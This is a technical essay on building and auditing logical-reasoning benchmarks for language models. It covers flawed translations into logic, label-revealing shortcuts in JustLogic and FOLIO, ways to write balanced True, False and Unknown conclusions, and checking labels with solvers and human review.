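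A more serious problem is that the translation can change the logic. One of ProverQA's hard items is about a dog called Buster. Its proof establishes that he is obedient, then infers that he isn't playful from the premise that he is "either obedient or playful, but not necessarily both". Another premise is that he is playful or loving or both, so the proof concludes that he is loving, and the item is labeled True. But "not necessarily both" allows both. Buster can be obedient, playful and unloving while every premise holds, so the correct label for the English text is Unknown.

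Qi and colleagues show the models they test a worked example with a similar fault. Several premises together entail that a woman called Paola is not skilled in mathematics. According to another, she is either skilled in mathematics or artistically inclined, "but surprisingly, she is actually both". This was presumably the translating model's wording for an "or" that allows both, but it makes the premises contradict each other, so strictly they entail every conclusion and its negation.

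The same wording also came up in *Prove What You Can* (2026), which describes a system that translates benchmark items into logic for a solver. In 56 ProverQA items whose labels the system revised, the translated premises contradicted each other. In 17 of these, the system had read an "either … or" premise as allowing both options, where ProverQA's generator meant exactly one. The system may be partly at fault, but a benchmark should make clear whether both options can be true.

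Zheng and colleagues criticise ProverQA because it is unclear whether its translations preserve the logic. Their generator gives the language model less freedom. The model first picks one kind of thing for the whole item to be about, such as students at a university. It then lists a meaning for every property, keeping the meanings positive and independent of each other, and writes the sentences in a set form like "For every student, if …". These constraints and a final solver check make the method safer, but the text is close to what a fixed template would produce. The method also needs a capable model. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, often strayed from the listed meanings, so Zheng and colleagues used the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2.

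Language models also tend to repeat certain phrases. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) measured how well these phrases predict a label. They used an older benchmark, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, for which crowd workers had read a photo caption and written three sentences: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Proebsting and Poliak gave the same instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, then trained a small classifier to guess the label of a sentence without seeing the caption. It was right 72% of the time on sentences by people and 86–96% of the time on sentences by the models, where random guessing would score 33%.

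GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training items, because people in most photos are doing something else, which makes the sentence false. Such repeated phrases can reveal the label even when the label is correct. In a manual check of 300 items, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 92.7% for the crowd workers.

This should be less of a problem for ProverGen, because its model translates formulas and doesn't have to invent a sentence to fit a label. Chen and colleagues nevertheless decided against using a language model for JustLogic. They considered it too unreliable for deduction, since it may ignore instructions, make things up or get the logic wrong. Buster and Paola suggest that their concern had merit, at least for the models of 2024.

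### Natural text or odd text

Natural stories let a model use what it knows about the world, and random sentences mostly prevent this. But a model might fail on random sentences because the text is strange, and its score would then understate its ability to reason.

Chen and colleagues tested this with perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text word by word. A perplexity of 20 means, roughly, that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words at each step. If JustLogic's language were unfamiliar to models, its perplexity should be much higher than that of other benchmarks. With Llama 3 8B and a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, JustLogic's perplexity was about the same as FOLIO's and lower than that of LogiQA 2.0 and two program-generated benchmarks, ProofWriter and CLUTRR. Chen and colleagues conclude that the odd language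 probably doesn't prevent models from understanding the questions.

The low perplexity shows only that the sentences look familiar. Perplexity is averaged over the whole text, and much of JustLogic consists of a few repeated phrases and of sentences taken from existing writing, both of which are easy to predict. The claims that one sentence follows from an unrelated one are strange, but they take up very few words. A low average therefore doesn't show that models handle the connections between sentences as well as they would in a sensible story.

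A more direct test keeps the logic fixed and changes only the words. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) did this in *LogicSkills*, using ordinary English and nonsense words, and found little difference in accuracy. This suggests that odd text is fairly harmless, and such text is probably the better choice for measuring deduction alone. Natural text is still needed to test whether a model can reason from the prose people write, where it has to work out the logical form of each sentence itself.

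ProverGen's invented characters are a reasonable compromise, since no model can know in advance whether Sawyer is a successful dancer. But plausible rules still offer shortcuts. For example, Buster's story states that he behaves properly, and the proof then takes three steps to show that he is obedient, which most readers would infer directly from his behavior.

Zheng and colleagues ask their translating model for properties with independent meanings, which should prevent this, but it didn't always comply. One of their mathematics items has the premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2 and the conclusion that no natural number is a Mersenne number. The label is Unknown, because the premises don't connect the two properties. But Mersenne numbers are one less than a power of 2, so they are odd, and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 used this to answer True. Zheng and colleagues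 count that as an error caused by outside knowledge. It is an error only if "Mersenne number" means nothing beyond what the premises say about it, and a designer who wants that would do better to use a made-up word.

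## Writing True, False and Unknown conclusions that give nothing away

A designer needs one proof of a True conclusion, or one proof of the negation of a False one. An Unknown conclusion needs two situations in which every premise holds, one where the conclusion is true and one where it is false. Until the designer has both, there may be an unnoticed proof of the conclusion or its negation.

The easy way to make sure a conclusion is Unknown is to write about something the premises don't mention. If a story never mentions Joey, its premises can settle whether he is a wild turkey only if they imply that everything is a wild turkey or that nothing is. An irrelevant conclusion is therefore almost always Unknown, but a model can label it correctly without reasoning. This makes good Unknown conclusions the hardest to write.

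### Tom, Joey and the wild turkeys

FOLIO's wild turkey story has this problem. A model can answer all three of its conclusions with a rule that never combines two premises:

1. If the name in the conclusion isn't in the premises, answer Unknown.
2. If a premise is the conclusion with "not" added, answer False.
3. Otherwise, answer True.

The rule answers Unknown for "Joey is a wild turkey" because no premise mentions Joey. It answers False for "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" because the second premise is "Tom is not an Eastern wild turkey", and True by default for "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey". If we delete the premise that Tom is not an Osceola wild turkey, the correct answer for the last conclusion changes to Unknown because Tom could be an Osceola, but the rule still answers True.

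The writer had little choice but to use a new name, Joey, in the Unknown conclusion. The premises settle whether Tom belongs to each of the six types, so no conclusion about Tom in the story's own vocabulary can be Unknown. A new property, such as where he lives, would be as easy to spot as a new name. Deleting the premise that Tom is not an Osceola wild turkey would have left his type open. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" would then be Unknown, "Tom is a Gould's wild turkey" False, and "Tom is an Osceola or an Ocellated wild turkey" True, all with the same name and the same few words.

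New names can also appear in True and False conclusions. Under the first premise, every wild turkey belongs to one of six types, so "Joey is a wild turkey but belongs to none of the six types" is False, and "If Joey is a wild turkey, he belongs to one of the six types" is True. With a few conclusions like these in the data set, a new name would no longer indicate that the answer is Unknown.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), a study of how models revise their answers when they lose a premise, systematically deletes premises from FOLIO stories. Each True or False conclusion gets two edited stories. One lacks a premise that the proof needs, which makes the conclusion Unknown, and the other lacks one that the answer doesn't depend on. Without the second kind, a missing premise would always mean Unknown. Deletion can never turn True into False, because the full story proves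 everything that the shortened one proves. The 500 base test cases come from only 24 FOLIO cases through renaming, shuffling and negation, so they contain much less logical variety than 500 separately written cases would.

### How JustLogic gave away its labels

Chen and colleagues chose the safe method for JustLogic's Unknown conclusions. Their program builds a proof and uses its conclusion for True items and the negation of that conclusion for False items. For Unknown items, it picks another sentence on the same topic from GenericsKB, excluding every sentence in the argument. The exclusion keeps the label correct, since a sentence from the argument might follow from the premises. It also means that True and False conclusions always repeat a statement from the premises, while Unknown conclusions don't.

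Chen and colleagues checked all 7,000 items with truth tables, and the results disagreed with the labels on 28. The check confirmed every proof, so these 28 are probably items labeled Unknown whose new sentence the premises happened to prove or disprove.

In the late-2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues describe a rule that exploits the repetition:

1. If the statement in the conclusion doesn't occur in the premises, answer Unknown.
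2. If it does occur, answer False if the conclusion contains a negating phrase, such as "does not reflect reality", and True if it doesn't.

This rule scores 71.8% using only the text and 79.6% when given the generator's record of which sentence each letter stands for. The second score is well above GPT-4o's (65.6%) and close to DeepSeek R1's (80.9%), and only three of the ten models tested did better.

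The first step, separating Unknown items from the rest, matters most. It is correct 98.1% of the time with the generator's record and 89.2% of the time with the text alone. The longest run of words that a conclusion shares with the premises averages about 10 words for True and False items and 2.5 for Unknown ones.

The second step is right on about 72% of True items and 71% of False ones, probably because the generator negates the conclusion of its proof only 30% of the time. In the other 70%, the True version is a positive statement and the False version a negative one, which is the pattern the rule relies on. If the generator negated half of its conclusions, the second step would do no better than chance, and the rule's score would fall to about 66%.

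The phrases around the conclusions are a separate cue. The generator puts True and False conclusions into set phrases but usually copies Unknown ones directly from the database, so 94.2% of True conclusions and 99.1% of False ones have such a phrase, compared with 37.9% of Unknown ones. A rule that uses this cue and ignores the premises scores 66.4%, slightly more than GPT-4o scored when given the whole item.

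A common check for cues is to train a simple word-counting classifier on the premises and conclusion together, but this would have missed these cues. Chen and colleagues trained two such classifiers, which scored 37.0% and 38.4%, barely above the 35.0% for always answering Unknown. Counting the words of the whole item doesn't capture the repetition, which is a relation between the conclusion and the premises. The same kind of classifier scored 63.2% when it saw only the conclusion.

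### What the cue did to the scores

Accuracy on each label shows which answers were easy for the models. All figures are percentages, and the last column covers only items the rule gets wrong.

| Model | All items | True | False | Unknown | Rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8 | 86.9 | 83.2 | 95.6 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9 | 78.6 | 69.3 | 95.5 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 56.7 | 45.1 | 92.9 | 55.1 |
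| Llama 3 70B | 64.6 | 54.9 | 40.1 | 96.2 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.8 | 58.1 | 46.6 | 67.8 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8 | 25.3 | 32.7 | 94.3 | 43.5 |

Every model was most accurate on Unknown items. GPT-4o-mini got 94.3% of the Unknown items right but only 25.3% of the True ones. It answered Unknown to 67.7% of all items, although only 34.9% of them are Unknown, so about half of its Unknown answers were wrong.

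A model can answer an Unknown item correctly just by failing to find a proof. *Are you Talking Logic to Me?* (2026), a study of how language models handle syllogisms, suggests that Unknown may be the hardest kind of reasoning because the reader can neither confirm nor refute the conclusion. That may be true of a reader who checks both possibilities. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes conclusions that the premises leave open from Unknown answers that come from a model's own uncertainty. JustLogic's cue gives models another way to answer correctly, so high scores on its Unknown items are weak evidence of reasoning.

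Chen and colleagues kept the test set and re-scored the models on the items that the rule gets wrong. They conclude that the cue inflates the weaker models' scores substantially and the strongest model's very little, and GPT-5.5's lead over Llama 3 70B did grow from 24.2 to 34.1 points. But Llama 3 8B, one of the weakest models, lost only 2.7 points, while DeepSeek R1 lost 14.6.

The drops don't prove that the models used the cue, either. Most of the items the rule gets wrong are True or False, so a model that answers Unknown too readily will do worse on them even if the repetition has no effect on its answers. These items might also be harder, since many of them probably have negated conclusions. People did slightly better on them than on the whole test (77.8% against 73.0%), which is evidence against this, but only 18 people took part, and each answered just seven questions.

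Chen and colleagues point out that taking Unknown conclusions from the premises would remove the repetition cue but not the cue from the set phrases. The generator would also have to use these phrases for Unknown conclusions as often as for True and False ones, and negate the conclusions of its proofs half the time.

Some of JustLogic's arguments already contain a suitable Unknown conclusion. In the item about relics and fertilizers, "Dogs are capable of barking" repeats one half of an "either … or" premise, and the other premises don't settle which half holds, so the conclusion is Unknown. A model that relies on what it knows about dogs will get it wrong.

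Some arguments leave no statement undecided. The premises "if p then q" and "p" settle both p and q, as do "if p then q; not q" and "p or q; not p". These are three of JustLogic's seven argument forms, and a proof built only from them settles every statement it contains. To get an Unknown conclusion from those statements, the designer has to change a premise.

### Making a near-miss Unknown

A near-miss Unknown is an item that would be True or False if one premise were slightly different. The James story from HybLogic is a good starting point. Adding its missing premise, "James is an employee", makes "James is not good at time management" True. The proof works backwards from his lack of promotion chances through three rules, linking promotion to performance, performance to efficiency, and efficiency to time management.

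To turn this conclusion into a near-miss Unknown, a designer can do the following:

1. Write out the proof and pick an "all" premise that it needs. Here we pick "All employees who are efficient in their daily work perform better than others."
2. Replace the premise with its converse, which swaps the two halves: "All employees who perform better than others are efficient in their daily work."
3. Look for a situation in which all the premises hold and the conclusion is false.
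4. Look for another situation in which all the premises hold and the conclusion is true.

If both situations exist, the label is Unknown. In the new story, they could look like this:

| | Conclusion false | Conclusion true |
|---|---|---|
| Good at time management | James | Ana |
| Efficient in daily work | James | Ana |
| Performs better than others | nobody | nobody |
| More chances of promotion | nobody | nobody |
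| Exercises every week | nobody | nobody |

James and Ana, both employees, are the only people in either situation. The first column is the countermodel, where James manages his time well and works efficiently but doesn't outperform anyone and has no special prospects. Each column includes a good time manager who doesn't exercise, as the first premise requires. The reversed premise holds because nobody performs better than others.

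The two stories contain exactly the same words and have the same conclusion. Any method that only counts words, or reads only the conclusion, must give the same answer to both and can be right about only one. A model that treats "all A are B" as also meaning "all B are A" will answer True both times. The new premise is about as plausible as the old one, so a model can't use common sense to detect the change.

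The edit doesn't work on every premise. The conclusion stays True if the proof doesn't use the reversed rule, or if a second proof works without it. So the search for the two situations is necessary even when the edit looks damaging.

The same edit also gives useful comparison items:

| Conclusion | Original story | Premise reversed |
|---|---|---|
| James is not good at time management. | True | Unknown |
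| James is good at time management. | False | Unknown |
| James does not perform better than others. | True | True |
| James performs better than others. | False | False |

The last two labels don't change because they depend only on the rule about promotion, so a model that learned to answer Unknown whenever it saw the reversed premise would get both wrong. Near-miss Unknowns also need True or False twins because a model that answers Unknown whenever it can't find a proof will get every near miss right. A designer should therefore count a pair as solved only if the model gets both items right. If GPT-4o-mini did as badly on the True twins as on JustLogic's True items, it could solve at most about a quarter of the pairs with a True twin.

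Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022) built the *RobustLR* benchmark from small edits like this. In one example, Charlie is tall, and Erin is kind if Charlie is tall, so "Erin is kind" is True. Changing the rule to "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall and round" makes the conclusion Unknown. "Round" appears nowhere else in that story, but the word alone doesn't reveal the label, because other versions also state that Charlie is round, which makes the conclusion True again, or that he is not round, which keeps it Unknown.

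RoBERTa-large, trained on similar data, was almost perfect on new items like those in its training set. It scored 0.47 out of 1 on the edited items, using a measure that combines missed and mistaken answers for each label. Three computer-science graduate students averaged 0.88 on a sample. When Sanyal and colleagues removed all Unknown items from the training and test data, the model's score rose to 0.83. Some of this gain comes from having two labels to choose between instead of three, but the rise still suggests that much of the difficulty was in telling Unknown conclusions from ones that the premises prove or disprove.

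Changing "all" to "some" is a more troublesome way to make a near miss. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) includes the premise "Some cats are black" and the conclusion "All cats are black". The label is Unknown, and the mistake to avoid is False. But a reader could reasonably answer False, because "some" often suggests "not all" in conversation and everybody knows that there are white cats. We can't tell whether a wrong answer comes from one of these reasons or from bad logic.

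### Balancing the labels

Unknown conclusions are the hardest to write and the rarest in FOLIO's test set. True conclusions are the most common, which helps a model that leans towards answering True. Han and colleagues report that both GPT-4 and a RoBERTa-large model trained on FOLIO answered True more often than the other labels and did much better on True conclusions.

Their figures support the second claim better for GPT-4 than for RoBERTa-large. GPT-4 got 54.0% of the False and Unknown conclusions right and 64.2% of all conclusions, which implies about 80% on the True ones. RoBERTa-large got 61.9% of the False and Unknown conclusions right and 62.1% overall, which implies about 62% on True. The figures may come from different runs, but they show little advantage on True for RoBERTa-large.

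The newer models tend to answer Unknown on JustLogic, while GPT-4 has the opposite habit on FOLIO. How much such a habit raises accuracy depends on the mix of labels, so two benchmarks with different mixes can rank the same models differently even if their logic is equally hard. Using equal numbers of each label reduces this benefit, and reporting accuracy for each label makes the habits visible.

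But equal label totals aren't enough. JustLogic's test set is 32.8% True, 32.3% False and 34.9% Unknown, and the rule still scores 79.6%. The labels also need to be balanced among conclusions that look alike, such as those with a new name or those with "not". Sanyal and colleagues balanced the labels within each story by generating extra stories and discarding the unbalanced ones, so the number of facts or rules in a story barely helps predict the label.

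One way to get equal numbers of True and False items is to include each conclusion with its negation, since negation swaps True and False and leaves Unknown as it is. However, the word "not" can still reveal something about the label. In the James table above, the conclusions with "not" are True or Unknown and never False, because the proofs run backwards from something that James lacks.

A companion story whose inference runs forwards can correct this. If we replace the last premise with "James is good at time management", then "James has more chances of promotion" is True and "James does not have more chances of promotion" is False. Reversing the premise about efficient employees makes both Unknown again. With equal numbers of forward and backward stories, "not" occurs as often in True conclusions as in False ones.

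### Conclusions that begin with "if"

The form of a conclusion can also reveal its label when the conclusion is an "if" or "and" statement. "If P, then Q" is False only if the premises establish both P and the negation of Q. It is True if they rule out P, establish Q, or show that Q follows from P. "P and Q" is True only if the premises establish both halves, and it is False if they rule out either one. Unless designers plan for this, "if" conclusions will tend to be True, while "and" conclusions will tend to be False.

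This helps to explain why the QMFOL examples follow that pattern. Conclusion C of the James story is a useful exception because it is an "if" statement that is False. GPT-4 wrongly answered True, as a model guessing from the form would.

The logical meaning of "if" can also differ from the ordinary one. In the James story, "If James performs better than others, he exercises every week" is True in first-order logic, because the premises establish that he doesn't perform better. Most readers would say Unknown, since nothing in the story connects his performance to his exercise. A solver will confirm the label True, so a designer who relies on it alone won't notice the problem.

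*Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether models follow the logical or the ordinary meaning of "if". In first-order logic, "If it's raining, it's not raining hard" entails "If it's raining hard, it's not raining". "If the match is struck, it will light" also entails that it will light if it is struck after being soaked in water. People reject both inferences, and the models mostly did too. A benchmark that takes its labels from first-order logic would mark these answers wrong, although they reflect a sensible reading of the English.

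Designers can avoid most of this by asking about people whose situation the premises leave open. For example, "If Ana is an employee who is good at time management, she has more chances of promotion" is True on either reading, because it applies the story's general rules to her. Its converse, "If Ana is an employee who has more chances of promotion, she is good at time management", is Unknown. The same converse about James would be True, because he does not have more chances of promotion, which makes the if-part false. Neither conclusion about Ana depends on a premise that mentions her, so the pair also weakens the link between new names and Unknown.

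### Contradictory premises

Premises can contradict each other without anyone noticing. Suppose somebody adds "Tom is not an Ocellated wild turkey" to the turkey story. Tom is a wild turkey, and every wild turkey belongs to one of six types, but Tom now belongs to none of them. Each sentence looks fine alone, so the contradiction appears only when the reader combines all the premises. Contradictory premises entail every statement, so both "Joey is a wild turkey" and its negation become provable.

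The premises entail both the Joey conclusion and its negation, so a solver that checks the conclusion first will label it True, and one that checks the negation first will label it False. The designer therefore needs to check both every time. If the premises entail both, they are inconsistent.

*Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) reviewed FOLIO's Wikipedia-based stories and found some with inconsistent premises, along with ambiguous problems and wrong labels. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding* nevertheless assumes that the premises of curated benchmarks like FOLIO are consistent. The deletion study accepted a FOLIO story only if its formulas were consistent.

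Reversing a rule in a story can also introduce a contradiction, whereas deleting a premise from a consistent story never does. If a story states that James performs better than others and is not efficient, the rule that efficient employees perform better is compatible with it, but the converse, that employees who perform better are efficient, contradicts it. Every conclusion about the edited story would then be both provable and refutable, so the intended near miss would have no correct label.

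For an Unknown conclusion, the two situations in the near-miss procedure show that the premises are consistent, because all the premises hold in both. A True or False conclusion needs a separate consistency check, since a proof from contradictory premises can look just like a proof from consistent ones.

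## Checking the labels with a solver and human review

A solver can quickly check every label in a benchmark, provided somebody has written each sentence as a formula. It can't check whether each formula means the same as its sentence. A program and human reviewers checked FOLIO before its release, but later reviewers still found many wrong formulas and a smaller number of wrong labels.

### How a solver assigns a label

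Most solvers test entailment by looking for a contradiction. They add the negation of the conclusion to the premises, and if the result contradicts itself, the premises entail the conclusion. To choose among three labels, the solver has to run this test twice, once for the conclusion and once for its negation:

| Premises entail the conclusion? | Premises entail its negation? | Label |
|---|---|---|
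| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| No | No | Unknown |
| Yes | Yes | None, because the premises contradict each other |

In the turkey story, adding "Tom is not an Ocellated wild turkey" to the premises creates the contradiction described earlier, so "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is True. Neither "Joey is a wild turkey" nor its negation contradicts the premises, so that conclusion is Unknown.

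A solver may search forever when a conclusion doesn't follow, so a timeout doesn't show whether the conclusion follows. Mace4, a program that comes with Prover9, searches for small countermodels, and finding one proves that the conclusion doesn't follow. FOLIO's stories are simple enough that timeouts are rarely a problem. Brunello and colleagues gave Z3, another widely used solver, 30 seconds per query, and it never ran out of time on FOLIO.

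### How FOLIO's authors checked their labels

Han and colleagues noticed early on that FOLIO's human-written formulas translated sentences inconsistently, so they wrote a protocol. Under the protocol, formulas should keep as much of the sentence's meaning as possible, follow its structure, and ignore tense. They also shouldn't split a word's meaning into parts unnecessarily, so "John is a bachelor" becomes Bachelor(john).

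These conventions are safe only if no conclusion depends on what they leave out. A solver treats "Bachelor" as just a name for a property, so if a story says only that John is a bachelor, "John is not married" is labeled Unknown, although most readers would call it True. Ignoring tense can cause the opposite mistake. "Mia lived in Oslo" and "Mia lives in Oslo" become the same formula, so a solver will prove either one from the other.

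Reviewers then compared the sentences with their formulas and added missing background knowledge, such as the rule that if Ana is in Ben's family, then Ben is in Ana's.

In the last stage, Han and colleagues turned the formulas into code for a small inference engine from a Stanford computer science course. They wrote their own converter because they couldn't be sure that GPT-4 would convert every formula correctly. The engine returned True, False or Unknown for each conclusion, and they used these results to check the annotators' labels.

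### When the formulas don't match the English

In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) had language models translate FOLIO's stories into formulas and used Prover9 to work out the answers. One story's premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, that a person who gains knowledge becomes smarter, and that Harry read the book "Walden". FOLIO labels "Harry is smarter than before" True, but Prover9 returned Unknown when given GPT-4's formulas.

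Two facts were missing. GPT-4 left out that "Walden" is a book, which is in the English. The English never says that Harry is a person, so a perfect translation would also give Unknown. James's unstated employment is the same kind of gap.

FOLIO's own formulas can hide such gaps. In another story, a person either studies or teaches, no young person teaches, anyone who studies is a student, and all students are humans. Rose is young or a student, and Jerry is not a manager. FOLIO labels "Rose is a human or Jerry is a manager" as True. In the intended proof, if Rose is young, she doesn't teach, so she studies, which makes her a student and therefore a human.

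But the premises don't establish that Rose is a person. She could be a young cat that neither studies nor teaches, so the strict label is Unknown. FOLIO's formula for "a person either studies or teaches" is ∀x (Study(x) ∨ Teaches(x)), which leaves out "person" and means that everything studies or teaches. If the formula for "no young person teaches" leaves out "person" too, the proof works, and the solver confirms a label that the English doesn't support.

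Rose's formula is stronger than its sentence, but translations more often lose information, which can only remove proofs. Prover9 returned Unknown on 57% of the items when given GPT-4's formulas, while GPT-4 reasoning in words answered Unknown on 41%. When Prover9 returned True or False, its answer matched FOLIO's label 93% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-4 alone. Designers should therefore trust a solver's Unknown less than its True or False.

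### The mistakes in FOLIO's validation set

Before testing any models, Olausson and colleagues checked FOLIO's validation items and removed 22 of the 204:

- Ten had a different number of premises and formulas.
- Eight had formulas that led to a different label from the stated one, which they confirmed by hand.
- Four had formulas with unbalanced parentheses.

FOLIO's verification stage should have caught all of these. Perhaps some sentences or formulas changed after the last check.

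Of the remaining 182 items, GPT-4 reasoning in words and GPT-4 with Prover9 both missed the same 21, and Olausson and colleagues judged 16 of those to be ambiguous or wrongly specified. Without these 16, GPT-4's accuracy would rise from 75.3% to 82.5% in words and from 72.5% to 79.5% with Prover9. This correction is generous because it removes only faulty items that both methods got wrong.

Brunello and colleagues checked the whole validation set by hand. Two reviewers with backgrounds in mathematics or computer science each took half, then checked the other's half and discussed disagreements until they agreed. They found wrong formulas in 117 of 275 entries (42.5%). In 29 of these, the formula was malformed, for example because of a misspelled symbol or a missing parenthesis, and in the other 88 it was well formed but had the wrong meaning. They reported 107 wrong entries in an earlier version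 of their paper, so the exact number depends somewhat on judgement.

The 275 entries consist of 73 whole stories and 202 conclusions. A story has about six sentences and counts as wrong if any of them is wrong, so the error rate per sentence is much lower than 42.5%. Brunello and colleagues estimate that about 82% of the individual sentences have correct formulas. That is probably too high, since it assumes only one wrong sentence in each wrong story.

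The original formulas for a story about Bonnie, a member of a club, contain several errors. In the story, club members who are inactive and uninterested in their community chaperone high school dances, and members who chaperone dances are not students at the school. The formulas call the dances "highSchoolDances" in one premise and "highSchoolDance" in the other. A solver treats these as two different things, so it cannot combine the premises. The last premise also misspells Bonnie's name once, which creates a second person called "bonne". The auditors corrected both names and restored a missing parenthesis.

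The formula for the conclusion "Bonnie performs in school talent shows often" used the predicate "Perform", while the premises used "PerformOftenIn". No premise contained "Perform", so a solver would have answered Unknown even with the other mistakes fixed. Unknown is the correct label, so the item would have passed a label check for the wrong reason.

The auditors also reviewed 100 entries from MALLS, a collection of sentences with formulas written by GPT-4, and found errors in 42. One sentence is "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities". GPT-4 reversed the implication, so its formula means that every relaxing vacation includes both. If a designer used this formula in a story, the solver could not prove that a vacation with both is relaxing, but it would prove that any relaxing vacation has beautiful scenery. Both conclusions would get the wrong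 label.

Wrong labels were much rarer than wrong formulas. The auditors corrected 17 of the 202 labels (8.4%), including the one about the other James and his favourite season. When they ran Z3 on FOLIO's original formulas, its result differed from the stated label for about 36 conclusions (18%), so wrong labels caused fewer than half of the mismatches. Faulty formulas caused most of the rest, and the gaps in background knowledge mentioned earlier caused a few.

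Human agreement with the labels doesn't show that they are correct either. Han and colleagues had computer science students who knew first-order logic answer the test set, and they agreed with 96% of the labels. If 8.4% of the test labels were wrong, as in the validation set, students who applied the logic strictly would have agreed with about 92%. Either the test labels are more accurate than the validation labels, or the students made the same unstated assumptions as the annotators, such as that Harry is a person.

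### Ambiguous sentences

Some sentences have more than one reasonable formula, so they can't have a single correct label until somebody chooses a reading. Brunello and colleagues found such ambiguity in 49 of the 275 entries (17.8%). The table shows some of the types they describe, each with a conclusion whose label depends on the reading:

| Sentence | Weaker reading | Stronger reading | Conclusion: weaker / stronger |
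|---|---|---|---|
| Some pets are not mammals. | At least one pet | At least two pets | "At least two pets are not mammals": Unknown / True |
| Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds. | A pet may be both | No pet is both | "No pet of Peter's is both a monkey and a bird": Unknown / True |
| An organization is non-profit if it has a charitable mission and does not distribute profits. | These features are enough | These features are enough and also required | "All non-profit organizations have a charitable mission": Unknown / True |
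| The cube is red. | At least one cube is red | There is only one cube, and it is red | "All cubes are red": Unknown / True |

In each row, the conclusion follows from the stronger reading, but the weaker reading neither proves nor disproves it. If we negated the conclusions in the table, the labels would be Unknown under the weaker reading and False under the stronger one.

FOLIO's writing rules settle the meaning of "either … or", but Olausson and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the formulas. The formula for "an animal is either a rabbit or a squirrel" allows both to be true, while the formula for "a man is either kind or evil" does not. A solver can't detect this inconsistency because each formula is fine on its own.

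The auditors chose one reading for each type of ambiguity and marked the affected sentences, which is sensible when correcting someone else's data. A designer who is still writing the items can do better by rewording the sentences, for example by adding "but not both".

### Translation scores and label scores

Brunello and colleagues also tested how much the wrong formulas affect evaluations. They gave three language models the English sentences and a list of symbols with their meanings, and asked for formulas. Z3 then checked whether each formula was logically equivalent to the reference. On FOLIO, accuracy was 11 to 23 points higher with the corrected data than with the original. Gemma 4, an open model from Google and the strongest of the three, gained the most, probably because more of its correct formulas had failed to match the original references.

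These gains of 11 to 23 points are for translation, and the models' accuracy on True, False and Unknown answers wouldn't necessarily rise as much. A model that picks a label directly from the English doesn't use the formulas, so only changes to the labels affect its score. Correcting 17 of 202 labels can change accuracy by at most 8.4 points in either direction. A perfect reasoner would have scored 91.6% on the old labels, so small differences between strong models near that level mean little.

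Even the translation gains may not come entirely from better references. The models also received the corrected symbol lists, which are more consistent than the originals and may have made the task easier.

### Checking every possible case

Chen and colleagues could check JustLogic's labels more thoroughly because its logic only combines whole statements with "not", "if" and "or". Each statement is either true or false, so ten statements give 1,024 combinations, and a program can try them all. It keeps the combinations in which every premise is true and checks the conclusion in those. The search always finishes, so an Unknown label is as certain as a True one.

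This check confirmed every proof, matched 6,972 of the 7,000 labels, and found the premises consistent in every item. Chen and colleagues also found that no True conclusion could be derived with any of its premises missing. They give the number of proof steps as 27,000, but their counts for the seven argument forms add up to 28,000, which is also what 1,000 items of each size from one to seven would contain.

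FOLIO can't have a complete table like this, because statements with "all" and "some" can describe situations with any number of individuals. The fairest comparison with JustLogic's 99.6% is the 82% of FOLIO conclusions for which Z3 agreed with the label, since both figures compare labels with formulas. JustLogic's audit used the stored proofs, so it would not have caught a badly worded phrase like "One may reasonably assume that if". It also couldn't detect the cues described earlier, which can exist even when every label is correct.

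### Sending reviewers to the likely mistakes

Reading every formula is slow, so Brunello and colleagues tested whether a language model could decide what people should read first. The model received a sentence, the list of symbols and the existing formula, and judged whether the formula was correct. It could answer "yes", "no" or "?", where "?" meant it was unsure or the sentence was ambiguous. If it answered "no" or "?", it also wrote a replacement formula.

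Reviewers then check any output that the program couldn't parse, followed by the "?", "no" and "yes" entries, in that order. The resulting formula was correct 28% of the time after "?", 51% after "no" and 93% after "yes", averaged over three models and three data sets.

With Gemma 4 as the judge, 90% of FOLIO's formulas were correct after reviewing 17–20% of the entries, or about 50 of 275. Reviewing the original formulas in random order would take about 76% of the entries to reach 90%. In Gemma's best setup, reaching 95% took 35% of the entries. These figures come from a simulation in which the reviewer never makes a mistake and unreviewed entries keep the model's replacement formula.

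The choice of model matters a great deal. With GPT-4o-mini, reviewers would have to read about 46% of the entries to reach 90%. Prompts that told Gemma to be sceptical of the formulas worked worse than neutral ones. Brunello and colleagues tried the method on 213 correct formulas from a logic course, and it introduced errors into at most 5% of them. They recommend testing the method on a small sample before using it with a new model or data set.

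A benchmark with 10% wrong formulas may be acceptable for training but not for testing. Stories like FOLIO's take so long to write that having people read the whole test set adds little time. The model's verdicts are then most useful for deciding which items need a second reader.

### A review routine

A designer could combine these checks as follows:

1. Check the form of the data. Each premise needs one formula, the parentheses have to match, and each symbol needs the same spelling and number of arguments throughout the story. Look at any symbol that appears in a conclusion but not in the premises, such as "Perform" in Bonnie's story.
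2. Run a solver on each conclusion and its negation, and check that the premises are consistent. If the solver disagrees with the label, check the formulas before changing the label.
3. For each Unknown conclusion, describe in plain English the two situations that show it is Unknown. If one of them is absurd, like Rose being a cat, the story probably needs another premise.
4. Have a language model judge the formulas, and review them in the order above. Include a sample of the "yes" entries, because the model may have misread a sentence in the same way as the person who wrote the formula.
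5. Have somebody who hasn't seen the original sentences translate the formulas back into English, and compare the results. Olausson and colleagues suggest using a language model for this.
6. Answer the items with two different methods, such as a model reasoning in words and a model with a solver. Reread every item where both disagree with the label. Programs that check proofs have found mislabelled items in a similar way.
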